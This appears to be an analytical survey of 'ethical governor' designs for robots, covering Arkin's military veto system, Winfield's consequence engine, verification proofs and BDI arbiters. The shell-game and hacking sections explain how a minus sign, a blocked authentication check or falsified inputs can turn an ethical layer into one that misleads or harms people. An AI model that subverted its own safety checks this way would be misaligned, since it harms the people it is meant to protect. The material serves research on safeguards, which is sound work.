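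The other scenario reaches the last check. The drone finds a convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy breaks no prohibition, and an order to engage enemy convoys supplies the obligation. The search then tests release positions for a 500-pound bomb. It rejects one that would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid, and others that would hit the apartment building, because the convoy is not important enough to justify that harm. It selects a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

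These runs show that the software applies its rules in the intended order. They provide little evidence of how it would perform in a war, because the simulator supplied the identifications and the researchers made up the weapon statistics and the damage limits. The group did not test the governor on a real armed robot or compare its decisions with those of soldiers. Arkin told Paul Hyman, writing for *Communications of the ACM*, that he had received little or no feedback when he handed in the project and did not know whether the Defense Department meant to use it.

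### Keeping score after a strike

The governor evaluates a strike in advance, so the group added an "ethical adaptor" that responds to the results. After each strike, the robot estimates the actual damage and compares it with the forecast. If the damage was significantly worse, or if an operator criticises the robot, the adaptor raises a number called guilt, which never comes down during a mission unless an operator overrides it. As guilt passes successive thresholds, the robot loses access to its weapons, the most destructive first, until it can only do unarmed work such as reconnaissance. Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot does not feel anything.

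In their example, a bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building, neither of which the robot had predicted. The two deaths add 2 points of guilt, the excess of deaths over what the target justified adds 50, and the building adds 25. The system multiplies the total by 0.75, a factor that shrinks as the mission becomes more important. The maximum score is 100. The researchers chose these numbers arbitrarily, but the scoring method itself means that civilian deaths the robot predicted correctly need not add any guilt.

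*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises governors for judging single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of a system's deviations. The criticism fits Arkin's governor taken alone, but the adaptor already kept such a total, although only for the harm done by the robot's own weapons.

### The case for building it

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that armed robots will be deployed whatever researchers do, and that they could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. It does not act from fear or revenge, and it need not share the human tendency to ignore evidence that contradicts expectations, which Arkin thinks contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could also combine more sources of information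 than a person can, and report abuses by the soldiers around it.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 US Surgeon General's report on troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

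These figures show that people break the rules, which a veto is suited to prevent, but not that a robot would make fewer mistakes about whom it is shooting at. Any uncrewed aircraft also shares some of the robot's advantages. A pilot who flies a drone from Nevada is in no danger either and can wait before firing. Arkin would presumably answer that distance creates its own problem, since he also writes that it makes killing easier by hiding the victims.

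### Recognising a combatant

The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls the governor a "back-end system" that depends entirely on recognition systems nobody has built. The governor has no sensors of its own, so it cannot tell a wounded soldier from a baby. Better cameras would solve only part of the problem, because programmers also lack a usable definition of a civilian, which the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines as a person who is not a combatant. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that the distinction is hard even for humans when fighters wear no uniforms.

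Arkin and his colleagues explicitly assume that robots will be able to identify targets accurately, but concede that in most situations this was beyond the state of the art at the time. They reply that faster processing, a wider range of sensors and data from many vantage points should eventually let robots outperform people. Sharkey predicted that robots might manage limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but that human-level judgement might never be computable.

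More sensors help most when the relevant difference is visible. They can show that a man is carrying a rifle, but not whether he is a fighter or a shepherd guarding his flock. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow endorses the narrower proposal of confining armed robots to settings where targets are much easier to tell apart. A stretch of sea closed to civilian ships might qualify. A governor could enforce the boundary of such a zone fairly reliably because it would need only the robot's position and a map.

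The governor prototype contained a logic interpreter that drew conclusions from the evidence it received, but it had no means of finding out whether that evidence was true. Sharkey therefore overstates the problem when he writes that the governor has no inference engine.

### Putting a number on proportionality

Under the laws of war, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage of an attack. Sharkey separates the easy problem of choosing the weapon and aim point that do the least collateral damage from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all. US military software already helped with the easy problem. He imagines a strike near a school with 200 children, where the software reduces the deaths to fifty. Whether fifty deaths are acceptable still depends on questions such as whether the strike would turn the local population against the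 attackers, and Sharkey thinks only an accountable commander can weigh such questions.

The governor's search solves the easy version of the problem, but for the hard version it relies on the necessity rating and the damage table, which people have to supply. Arkin can fairly reply that the robot is not weighing lives against military advantage by itself, and that his design demands more than the minimum. The design follows Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to actively try to reduce civilian deaths, not merely avoid intending them.

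But a person fills in the table before anyone has seen the site. If the convoy had been rated 5 and every usable release position had endangered the apartment building, the table would have allowed high collateral damage. A prohibition would still have protected the hospital, but the residents of the apartment building were protected only by the convoy's rating.

### Whether a veto makes the weapon respectable

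Sharkey also worries about people calling such a machine "ethical" or "humane". He compares the governor to a thermostat that a court orders a care home to install after its owner let the residents freeze to save money. Installing it was a moral decision, but that doesn't make the thermostat moral. Policymakers who miss the difference may approve weapons because they believe the weapons have abilities they lack. He gives the example of the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who, in arguing against a ban on autonomous weapons, wrote that leading roboticists were working on algorithms for distinguishing civilians and judging proportionality, but cited only Arkin.

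This shows that people used an untested prototype as evidence in the policy debate, but not that it made any government more willing to deploy a weapon. Arkin defends his work on the grounds that the weapons are coming and somebody has to restrain them. He also called his results very preliminary and said it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed. Others who cite the work can easily leave out these caveats.

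The design tries to keep a person accountable. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) describe a companion "responsibility advisor" and discuss what happens when operators override the system. Sharkey doubts that responsibility can be assigned so neatly, since the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or whoever decided to deploy the robot might be at fault.

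Some objections would apply even to a perfect governor. In a report quoted by the news site Common Dreams, the campaign group Human Rights Watch explains that its argument from human dignity does not depend on the weapons producing wrong outcomes. Sparrow similarly objects that Arkin's test of whether robots would do better than people assumes a disputed consequentialist view of ethics.

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) makes the opposite complaint, that the governor is a bottleneck that cannot learn or generate lawful actions of its own. The designers made it a bottleneck on purpose, to force a second check before a robot fires. A governor that rewrote its own rules would also be much harder to verify.

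### A governor for Parkinson's care

Parkinson's disease can weaken control of the facial muscles until a patient's face shows little emotion. Caregivers may then misread how the patient feels, and the relationship suffers. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2017) adapts the military design for a companion robot that steps in when someone's dignity is at risk.

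The new governor keeps the two stages, the shared memory for evidence, and most of the constraint format, but replaces the constraints themselves with if-then rules. The armed version's only output was permission to fire, whereas a mediator has to choose what to say and do, so each rule has an extra field that points to a set of responses.

Four of the six rules prohibit the patient from yelling, using foul language, interrupting or staying silent for too long. The other two require the patient to stay until the session ends and everyone to be safe. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes, then checks whether the voice stays far enough above that level for long enough. A pressure sensor detects when the patient leaves the seat, with a delay so that shifting position does not count.

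If a patient swears repeatedly while doing something that their medical record lists as a risk, two rules fire. Safety has priority, so the robot says that this isn't safe and asks them to stop. It can also make a calming gesture, taken from its responses to anger, if that doesn't conflict with the movement for the safety response. If an intervention fails, the robot avoids repeating it.

| | Armed robot | Parkinson's mediator |
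|---|---|---|
| What the governor judges | The robot's own proposal to fire | The behaviour of two people |
| Source of the rules | Laws of war and rules of engagement | Clinical manuals and expert advice |
| Who has the obligations | The robot, which may have to attack | Mainly the patient, who has to stay |
| Output | Permission, with a weapon and position | Words and gestures |
| Result of doing nothing | No strike | The conversation continues |

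Like the governor for armed robots, the mediator's governor depends on evidence. A patient who is listening and one who has withdrawn are both silent, and the governor has only a time limit to tell them apart. Its mistakes lead to awkward remarks rather than deaths, so the design is safer to try in the mediator.

The rules are also oddly one-sided. The project was motivated by caregivers who misread patients, yet five of the six rules apply to the patient's behavior, and none covers a dismissive caregiver. Some of the rules came from a manual on treating substance abuse. An occupational therapy expert who reviewed them asked that the robot's responses not blame patients and that safety come first, and the researchers revised the system accordingly. They used a new version of the ethical adaptor for the caregiver's side. It checks for a gap between the patient's shame and the caregiver's empathy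 and responds with nonverbal cues, according to the project page for *Intervening Ethical Governor*.

The researchers put this mediating governor on a humanoid robot, filmed staged interventions, and interviewed people aged 60 or older about whether the robot's responses in the videos were appropriate. The interviews did not test whether the robot improved anyone's care. *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018) describes a successor that starts from the relationship instead of a list of patient misbehaviour. It uses a model to identify when the relationship has entered a problematic state, then selects an intervention.

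Both governors work from a fixed list of rules about the present situation. Alan Winfield and colleagues later built robots that simulate the outcomes of their options before acting. Dennis and Fisher generalised Arkin's constraint stage into their arbiter.

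## Robots that simulate outcomes before acting

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) designed a governor that simulates each of the robot's options to predict what would happen to the robot and anyone nearby, then compares the results. It needs no list of forbidden actions. Standing still is one of the options, so the governor also counts the harm the robot would allow by doing nothing. Arkin's governor, by contrast, treats holding fire as the safe default.

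### The consequence engine

Winfield and colleagues call the simulating component a consequence engine. It runs in parallel with the robot's ordinary controller, which could work without it, and repeats four steps:

1. Load the current position and heading of the robot and of each person nearby.
2. For each option, simulate the robot carrying it out while the people and the surroundings behave as expected.
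3. Score the predicted outcome separately for the robot and for each person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. Apply a selection rule to the scores and pass the result to the controller.

In their example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. A low-speed collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10.

| Robot's option | Score for robot | Score for human | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Only the human falls |
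| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They bump into each other |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Only the human falls |

The robot first compares the human's scores across the options. If they are all the same, it chooses whatever is safe for itself. If they differ, it chooses the option with the lowest score for the human. Here it chooses "ahead and right" and bumps into the human to keep her out of the hole.

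The rule resembles Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. Winfield and colleagues do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical. The rule is crude. It never compares the human's gain with the robot's loss, so the robot would destroy itself to reduce her score from 4 to 3. And if she is going to fall whatever the robot does, her scores are all equal, so the robot protects itself.

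### Trials with one and two humans

The researchers tested the engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. The robot with the engine, A, had to cross a 220 by 180 centimetre arena to a goal beyond a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Another e-puck, H, stood in for the human. H had no information about the hole and drove straight at it, but it swerved around obstacles, so A could rescue H by getting in its way.

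The engine restarted every half second. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each cycle allowed 300 seconds of simulated time. That was enough to simulate 10 seconds ahead for each of about 30 options, which were points on a six-by-five grid that robot A could drive to. The physical version scored each point by adding a pull towards the goal to a stronger pull towards any robot in danger, rather than applying the if-then rule directly. It switched on the stronger pull only when the simulation predicted a fall.

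Winfield wrote on Robohub, a robotics news site, that the engine tells the robot what not to do, rather than what to do. That description fits the design better than it fits the e-puck version, in which the pull towards an endangered robot sends A to the rescue.

On its own, robot A avoided the hole in every run. With one human proxy, H, in the arena, A intercepted H every time and then continued to its goal. The researchers then added a second proxy at the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs with two proxies, A saved both in 3 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14 (Winfield, 2014, *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*).

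Robot A usually had time to save at least one proxy. Videos of the failures showed it starting towards one proxy, detecting that the other was also in danger, and turning back, until it was too late to reach either. Winfield calls this dithering. In the 19 more successful runs, small chance differences in starting times and positions made the engine detect one danger first, which broke the tie.

A dithers because the engine starts afresh every half second, with no record of what it chose before, so A can abandon a rescue it has begun. Starting afresh also lets the engine correct its errors as A gets closer, since the simulation assumes that H drives in a perfectly straight line and a real e-puck doesn't.

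The team didn't add a rule for choosing between the proxies because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write one. That is a good reason not to program a preference for one person over another, but a weaker reason to leave out a rule that makes the robot finish the rescue it has started. Such a rule wouldn't rank one person above another, and it would probably have saved someone in many of the 14 failures. A reader of Winfield's post pointed out that Asimov's robots, in *The Robots of Dawn*, break exact ties at random and then stick to the choice.

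These trials show that a simple robot can run such predictions fast enough to act on them. They provide little evidence about whether a robot could rescue people, because the "humans" always swerved, overhead cameras supplied everyone's position, the simulator ran on a laptop, and the programmers had entered the hole's location in advance.

### Verifying the selection rule

Successful trials cannot establish that the engine always prefers the least harmful option. To address this, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rewrote the engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* as a short declarative program, which states what makes an option best and leaves the search to an interpreter. The programmer supplies a table of how severe each outcome is and a list of actor types in order of priority. The engine keeps the options with the lowest total severity for the first type on the list, then narrows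 those down using the next type, and so on.

Filtering the options first for the human and then for the robot reproduces the original rule. The first filter removes options that are worse for the human. If all the options are equally good for the human, it keeps them all, and the second filter removes those that are worse for the robot.

The researchers first put this engine into a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre, a robot and two humans. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. Using a model checker, the researchers proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody fell, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the human. They did prove that if the robot can always find a safe path to a human it believes to be in danger, it never comes to believe that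 the human has fallen.

That property held for both humans. But the researchers also exported the model to PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities, and found that the first human never fell while the second fell with probability 0.71875. The results are compatible because the property applies only under a condition that fails in the runs where the second human falls. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, and by the time it could detect the danger, the hole was in the way. A reader who saw only the proof could easily think the second human was safe.

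To find out whether the engine was at fault, the team checked it without any particular world. They gave it four abstract options and let each have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides, the robot collides. There are 16 combinations per option and 65,536 for all four options. The model checker proved that the engine selects an option in which it predicts that the human will fall only if it predicts the same for all the others. It proved similar properties for the other outcomes. The engine therefore applies its priorities correctly, and the second human's falls come from the setting and the robot's opening move.

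These proofs apply to the new program, not to the Python code that drove the e-pucks. The new language cannot express that a terrible outcome for the robot should outweigh a trivial one for a human, and it evaluates an outcome the same way in every context. It also evaluates one action at a time, so the robot can end up in a situation where every remaining option is bad.

### A layer that proposes its own options

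To avoid the weakness of governors that only veto or rank suggestions, the e-puck team had the controller suggest every point on a grid. This works in a small arena but would take far too much computation in most places. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues let the governor generate options when needed.

Their "ethical layer" sits between the part of the controller that chooses tasks and the part that turns tasks into movements. A simulation module predicts the result of each proposed task. If every task would leave the human too close to danger, a planner module adds three more. One is to walk to the earliest point on the human's path that the robot can reach before her, and the other two are to walk to points further along the path. The simulation module tests these too, and a decision module picks one task from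 the whole set.

The decision module is a BDI program, although it uses only beliefs and rules and has no goals. It compares tasks on one measure at a time and moves to the next measure only if they tie:

1. Which task keeps the human further from danger?
2. If the human has given an order, which task better fulfils it?
3. Which task keeps the robot further from danger?
4. If the human is close to danger, which task needs less walking? If she is not, which gives the robot more time to wait at the interception point?

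The first three questions follow Asimov's three laws, which the researchers used as a familiar test case, not as a serious code of ethics. A threshold determines when two tasks count as equally good for the human. In most of the trials, they did if both left her more than 1.5 metres from danger. Without the threshold, the robot would disobey an order if doing so kept her even one centimetre farther from danger.

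The team tried the layer on a NAO, a small humanoid robot, with a second NAO standing in for the human. The arena held a dangerous object, A, and a safe one, B.

| Robot's task | Human proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A, as its own goal | Stands still | Robot goes to B |
| Go to A, on the human's order | Stands still | Robot goes to A |
| Go to B, as its own goal | Walks towards A | Robot blocks the path, then goes to B |
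| Go to A, on the human's order | Walks towards A | Robot blocks the path, then goes to A |

These four trials left out the tie-breakers in question 4. The robot intercepted the human proxy from the side because the simulator's estimate of the walking time was wrong. A fifth trial used the tie-breakers and smaller danger zones, and the robot chose a later interception point with more waiting time. The extra time made up for the simulator's error, and the robot was standing on the path when the proxy arrived. Bremner and colleagues report only one representative trial for each setting, so their results don't give a failure rate to compare with the 14 failures in 33 runs of the e-puck experiment. Their robot also walked about twice as fast as the proxy.

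The layer includes a recorder, the "ethical black box", which stores time-stamped records of positions, options, scores, the robot's beliefs, the rule it applied and the result of each comparison. If the robot walks up to the dangerous object, an investigator can check whether it believed someone had ordered it there. The e-pucks' weighted sum would have left only one number per option, so an investigator could see which option won but not which consideration decided it.

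### What the proof covers

Bremner and colleagues wrote software that translates the decision module automatically into a model that a model checker can search. The checker then supplied every combination of beliefs and comparison results that the module might receive. The team set out to prove four properties:

- If the module selects a task that puts the human in significant danger, the alternative would put her in greater danger.
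- If it selects a task that fulfils the human's order less well than the alternative, the alternative would put her in more danger.
- If it selects a task that is more dangerous for the robot, the alternative would either fulfil the order less well or put the human in more danger.
- It always ends up selecting some task.

With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and the checker proved each of the first three properties in under a minute. With three tasks, the researchers stopped the search after a week. The fourth property failed quickly because some of the supplied inputs were circular. Task 1 beat task 2, task 2 beat task 3, and task 3 beat task 1, so no task was best and the module selected none.

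Real distances cannot form such a circle. If task 1 leaves the human further from danger than task 2, and task 2 further than task 3, then task 1 also leaves the human further from danger than task 3. Once the team added this assumption to the checker, the model shrank to about 1.7 million states and all four properties held for three tasks, after roughly three days of computing each.

In the rescue trials, though, the module chose among five tasks, two from the controller and three from the planner. The researchers consider three tasks enough because the planner adds three. The result probably extends to five because the properties compare tasks in pairs, but the checker did not examine five tasks.

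Everything that feeds the decision module, or carries out its choice, lies outside the proof:

| Part | A failure that the proof would not detect |
|---|---|
| Tracking cameras | They report the human in the wrong place |
| Simulator | It predicts that she will walk straight to an object, but she turns |
| Planner | None of its interception points would stop her |
| Distance calculations and thresholds | 1.5 metres from this hazard is not far enough |
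| Walking | The robot falls over or arrives late |

Bremner and colleagues accept this because they aimed, as in Fisher's earlier work, to verify the robot's reasons and not the outcomes. This is a substantial limit for a rescue robot, which moves because of a prediction about a person. The simulator bases this prediction on four simple assumptions: the person walks in a straight line, is heading for an object in the arena, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops if the robot comes within half a metre.

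### Inverting the score

A robot that can predict how to help a person can also predict how to harm her. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two NAO robots, one of them standing in for a human, in a version of the shell game. The arena had two buttons, one that earned a reward and one that earned a penalty. Only the robot knew which was which when the human proxy walked towards one of them.

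About once a second, the robot considered five options: do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either button. It inferred the human's target from her direction of movement and assumed that she would go wherever it pointed. For each option, it predicted where both of them would end up and gave each a desirability score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the predicted final distance, in metres, from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button, 0.92 half a metre away and almost 1 at a metre or more. One more line of code turned these scores into the option's value, and Vanderelst and Winfield changed only that line between the three experiments.

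| Version | Value of an option | If the human starts towards the right button | If she starts towards the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Her score | Does nothing | Points to the right button, and she switches |
| Competitive | The robot's score | Takes the button and blocks her | Takes the right button and ignores her |
| Aggressive | Minus her score | Points to the wrong button, and she switches | Does nothing |

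Suppose she is walking towards the wrong button. The robot predicts a score of 0.08 for her if it does nothing and almost 1 if it points to the right button, so the ethical version points. The aggressive version makes the same predictions but negates the scores. Since −0.08 is higher than −1, it does nothing and lets her lose.

The three versions can share the rest of the code because none of it contains a preference. The prediction that she will follow a pointing arm is equally useful for guiding her and for misleading her. A better model of what she wants and how she reacts makes the robot better at both.

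The experiment doesn't measure how easily a robot could deceive a real person, because the researchers programmed the proxy to obey the gesture. It also shows only what can happen in one design, in which a single number represents all the ethical considerations. Reversing the first comparison in Bremner and colleagues' decision module would have a similar effect, but an investigator could find the reversal in the log.

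### Winfield's change of mind

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, an earlier version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) reported the same three experiments and still advocated ethical robots, provided that laws prevented their misuse. That August, in *The Dark side of Ethical Robots*, Winfield (2016) wrote that the benefits far outweighed the risks and that driverless cars might leave engineers no choice. He thought the answer was to make a robot's ethics impossible to hack.

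By February 2018 he had developed very serious doubts about embedding ethical decisions in safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even with strong governance, as he wrote in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018). The experiments had not changed, so his doubts came from a changed judgement of whether anyone could keep the code secure.

The 2018 paper describes three ways the ethics could go wrong. A manufacturer could secretly build in behaviour that exploits customers, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests. If the ethics are adjustable, a user or technician could choose bad settings. Attackers could also rewrite the rules, perhaps for a whole fleet of cars at once, which Vanderelst and Winfield consider the most serious risk. They accept that any driverless car can be hacked, but argue that explicit ethics make a car easier to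 turn into a weapon because a few rules then control its behaviour.

That last step is open to doubt. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk in order to avoid them, with or without an ethical layer. If its planner penalizes hitting someone, an attacker could instead turn that penalty into a reward. The argument is stronger for a machine like the shell-game robot, which would not need to model the player's wishes if it weren't designed to help her.

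### Protecting and checking the rule

One remedy, which Winfield favoured in 2016, is for the robot to check with a secure server that its ethical rules are genuine. If the check fails, the whole robot would shut down in the 2016 version of the paper, but carry on without its ethical layer in the 2018 version. An attacker could then disable the layer just by blocking the connection. Shutting down avoids that but may be dangerous for a car on a motorway. The authors doubt that either encryption or authentication would deter determined hackers, who could steal the keys.

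Readers who commented on Winfield's 2016 post questioned the design. One proposed several separate "ethical firewalls", including a processor wired directly to the motors that would stop any movement it predicted would hurt someone. An attacker would then have to corrupt several components instead of one line of code. But a check on physical contact would miss a misleading gesture. At least one firewall would therefore have to predict deception, which would require much of the same machinery as the layer it guards. Another reader suggested combining the ethical score with a score for effectiveness, so that inverting the result would make the robot ineffective as well as malicious. This would defeat a careless attacker, but one who understood the code could invert only the ethical score.

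Verification tests the scoring rule more directly. Dennis's slides for a 2021 talk, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, list three things worth proving about an ethical reasoner: that it always picks the least bad option according to its own theory, that it passes sanity checks such as obeying overriding safety or legal constraints, and that it chooses correctly in particular scenarios. The aggressive shell-game robot would pass the first test if its theory were the inverted score, since it maximises that score. It would fail a sanity check requiring that it never leave the human worse off than another available option would.

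Honest designers also need sanity checks. Dennis describes a smart home that would not evacuate its residents during a fire. Its designers gave safety a value of 10 and the inconvenience of leaving the house a value of −1, but also adopted a principle forbidding any intended negative consequence. Residents could reach safety only by leaving, so their leaving apparently counted as an intended negative consequence.

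A proof applies only to the program that the engineers checked. If someone later inserts a minus sign, the proof no longer applies to the robot, so the robot needs both verification and code protection. Neither protects the data the robot is given. In the shell game, the researchers told the robot at the start of each trial which button was correct. An attacker who falsified that information would make the ethical version point the human to the wrong button, even with its code intact and its scoring rule proved.

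## Several reasoners and one arbiter

Dennis and Fisher's 2018 design lets each evidential reasoner use whatever method fits its concern, because simulation does not suit every concern. They argued that simulated outcomes suit questions of physical safety but cannot establish a risk to someone's free will. A simulator can predict that a person will walk into a hole, for example, but not whether she would resent being stopped. For privacy, a simulation of how information spreads may be good enough for a social network, but probably not for a family and its health workers.

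They wanted the arbiter to be a declarative program so that people could read and verify its policy. For the same reason, they resisted multi-objective optimisation, the standard mathematical tool for balancing several goals. They left other choices open, such as whether a reasoner may propose its own actions, and whether its evidence should include how certain or severe a harm is and how many people it affects.

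### One suggestion from each reasoner

Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues turned the design into working code in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022). They used Jason, a programming language for BDI agents, and made each component a separate agent. An "execution agent" carries out the actions, and the agents exchange messages in a fixed order:

1. The execution agent reaches a decision that needs ethical reasoning and asks every evidential reasoner for a suggestion.
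2. Each reasoner applies its rules to its beliefs and sends the arbiter one action, with a score and a label such as "safety".
3. The arbiter waits until every reasoner has replied.
4. It multiplies each score by a weight that the developer has set for that type of reasoner.
5. It sends the action with the highest result to the execution agent.

None of this code refers to a particular application. For each new application, a developer writes the reasoners' rules, the weights and the instructions for carrying out each action.

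### A robot among radiation cells

The first test used a simulated inspection site laid out as a grid. A human walks from goal to goal, and some cells have low (yellow), medium (orange) or high (red) radiation. The robot tries to keep her out of these cells by staying close and warning her. She gets annoyed if the robot stays in a neighbouring cell for more than three steps in a row.

| Situation | Safety reasoner | Autonomy reasoner |
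|---|---|---|
| Human in danger, robot not near | Move towards her (red 3, orange 2, yellow 1) | Stay put (1, or 3 if she is annoyed) |
| Human in danger, robot near | Warn her (red 3, orange 2, yellow 1) | Move away (1, or 3 if she is annoyed) |
| No danger, robot near | Stay put (1) | Move away (2, or 3 if she is annoyed) |

Suppose the robot has followed the human for five steps and she then walks off, annoyed, towards a red cell. The safety reasoner suggests moving towards her, with a score of 3, and the autonomy reasoner suggests staying put, also with a score of 3. The default weights are 1.2 for safety and 1 for autonomy. The arbiter therefore compares 3.6 with 3, and the robot follows her. If the cell is orange, the safety score is 2, so the arbiter compares 2.4 with 3 and the robot stays where it is.

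Cardoso and colleagues ran the simulation for 200 steps at each of four settings.

| Weights (safety, autonomy) | Warnings | Red cells entered | Orange | Yellow | Longest annoyance (steps) | Decisions won by safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1 | 79 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 166 |
| 3, 1.5 | 77 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 168 |
| 1, 3 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 3 | 13 |
| 1, 3.5 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 0 |

Giving safety more weight than the default annoyed the human for longer without reducing her exposure. The researchers explain that warnings already had high scores, so raising them further made no difference. Giving autonomy much more weight nearly eliminated the warnings. At 3.5 there were none, and she walked into red cells three times.

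The scores explain why a small change in weight produces the large jump between the last two rows. The autonomy reasoner never submits less than 1, so at a weight of 3.5 its weighted score is at least 3.5. The safety reasoner's score cannot exceed 3, so no run at that setting could have produced a warning. At a weight of 3, the safety reasoner can at best tie, and the published code settles a tie in favour of the suggestion the arbiter reads first. The safety reasoner's 13 wins in that run must therefore all have been ties.

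Only the ratio between the two weights affects the decisions. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 on each side, the winner of a comparison can change only when that ratio passes 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1, 3/2, 2 or 3. A safety weight of 1.4 would produce the same decisions as 1.2. A developer who adjusts these weights is choosing from a short list of policies, and could instead write down which side wins in each situation. A site manager could check that list more easily than two decimal weights.

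The exposure figures are weaker evidence than the scores, because each setting had only one run. For example, the human entered 19 radiation cells in the third run and 18 in the fourth, a difference so small that it could be chance.

### Yes, no and maybe

The second test replaced numerical scores with recommendations. The air conditioning in a smart home detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room, and the house has to decide what to do. Each of four reasoners can suggest one action, which it marks "yes", "no" or "maybe".

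| Rank | Reasoner and action | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety: warn the parents | They are at home | They are out, and smoking is legal for minors |
| 2 | Legal: warn the authorities | Smoking is illegal for minors, this is a repeat and the parents are out | Smoking is legal for minors |
| 3 | Privacy: warn the teenager | This is the first time | This is a repeat and the parents are at home |
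| 4 | Reliability: log the event | Logging is on and there is a lot of smoke | Logging is off |

In every other situation the recommendation is "maybe". The arbiter sends every "yes" to the execution agent, which carries out the first on the list. If there is no "yes", the arbiter sends the "maybe" from the reasoner with the highest rank. If every recommendation is "no", the house does nothing. In the sample run, the only "yes" came from the privacy reasoner, so the house warned the teenager.

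This scheme behaves oddly in a harder case. Suppose smoking is illegal for minors, the teenager has done it before and the parents are out. The legal reasoner returns "yes" to warning the authorities. The safety reasoner, which has the highest rank, returns only "maybe" to warning the parents, because they are not at home. Any "yes" beats any "maybe", so the arbiter rules out warning the parents, and the house may report a child to the authorities without trying to reach the parents. If there is also enough smoke to log, there are two "yes" answers, and the arbiter chooses between them by the order of the list, regardless of rank.

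The privacy reasoner's "no" withdraws its own suggestion to warn the teenager but doesn't block any other reasoner's action. Cardoso and colleagues describe this version as closer to the classical governors, which veto. In Arkin's design, though, a single prohibition could stop a strike regardless of the reasons for it. None of the four reasoners in the house can block an action this way.

### Second choices

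The numerical version has a related gap. In the 2018 design, the evidential reasoners assess the options that the autonomous system supplies. In the implementation, each reasoner sends the arbiter only its favourite, so an option that every reasoner ranks second never arrives. Suppose the inspection robot could also shout a warning from where it stands, and suppose the two reasoners would score its options like this:

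| Option | Safety | Autonomy | Total with safety weighted at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move towards her | 3 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Shout from a distance | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Stay put in silence | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Shouting easily has the highest total, but the arbiter receives only "move towards her" at 3.6 and "stay put" at 3, so the robot follows her.

Agreement between reasoners also has no effect on the arbiter's choice. If three reasoners suggest the same action with a score of 2 each and a fourth suggests a different action with a score of 3, the arbiter chooses the fourth's action when the weights are equal, because it selects the largest single score and doesn't add scores together. The researchers call this strategy utilitarian, but a utilitarian calculation would normally add up all the good and bad consequences of an action.

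Both problems would disappear if every reasoner scored every option. This would require more computation at each decision and more rules, since the autonomy reasoner would need to score shouting as well as walking. Someone would still have to add shouting to the list of options, unless the governor had a planner like the one Bremner and colleagues built.

### Scores on different scales

The arbiter treats a 3 from the safety reasoner and a 3 from the autonomy reasoner as values on the same scale. Nothing in the simulation establishes that a person annoyed with a robot suffers as much as one about to step into high radiation. The programmers chose both numbers, and a developer then adjusts their relative importance with a weight. If the programmers had scored the three radiation levels 1, 2 and 10, the order would be the same, but the robot would have warned a human near a red cell even with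 autonomy weighted at 3.5, unless she was already annoyed. The ethical judgement is therefore in both the scores and the weights, and someone who inspects only the weights will miss much of it.

Some of the trade-off between safety and autonomy is also made inside the reasoners. When the robot is near a human who is not annoyed, the autonomy reasoner gives "move away" a score of 2 if the human is safe and 1 if she is in danger. The lower score already weighs safety against autonomy, although this reasoner is supposed to assess autonomy alone. This weakens the case for verifying the arbiter separately, since a proof about the arbiter would not cover that trade-off.

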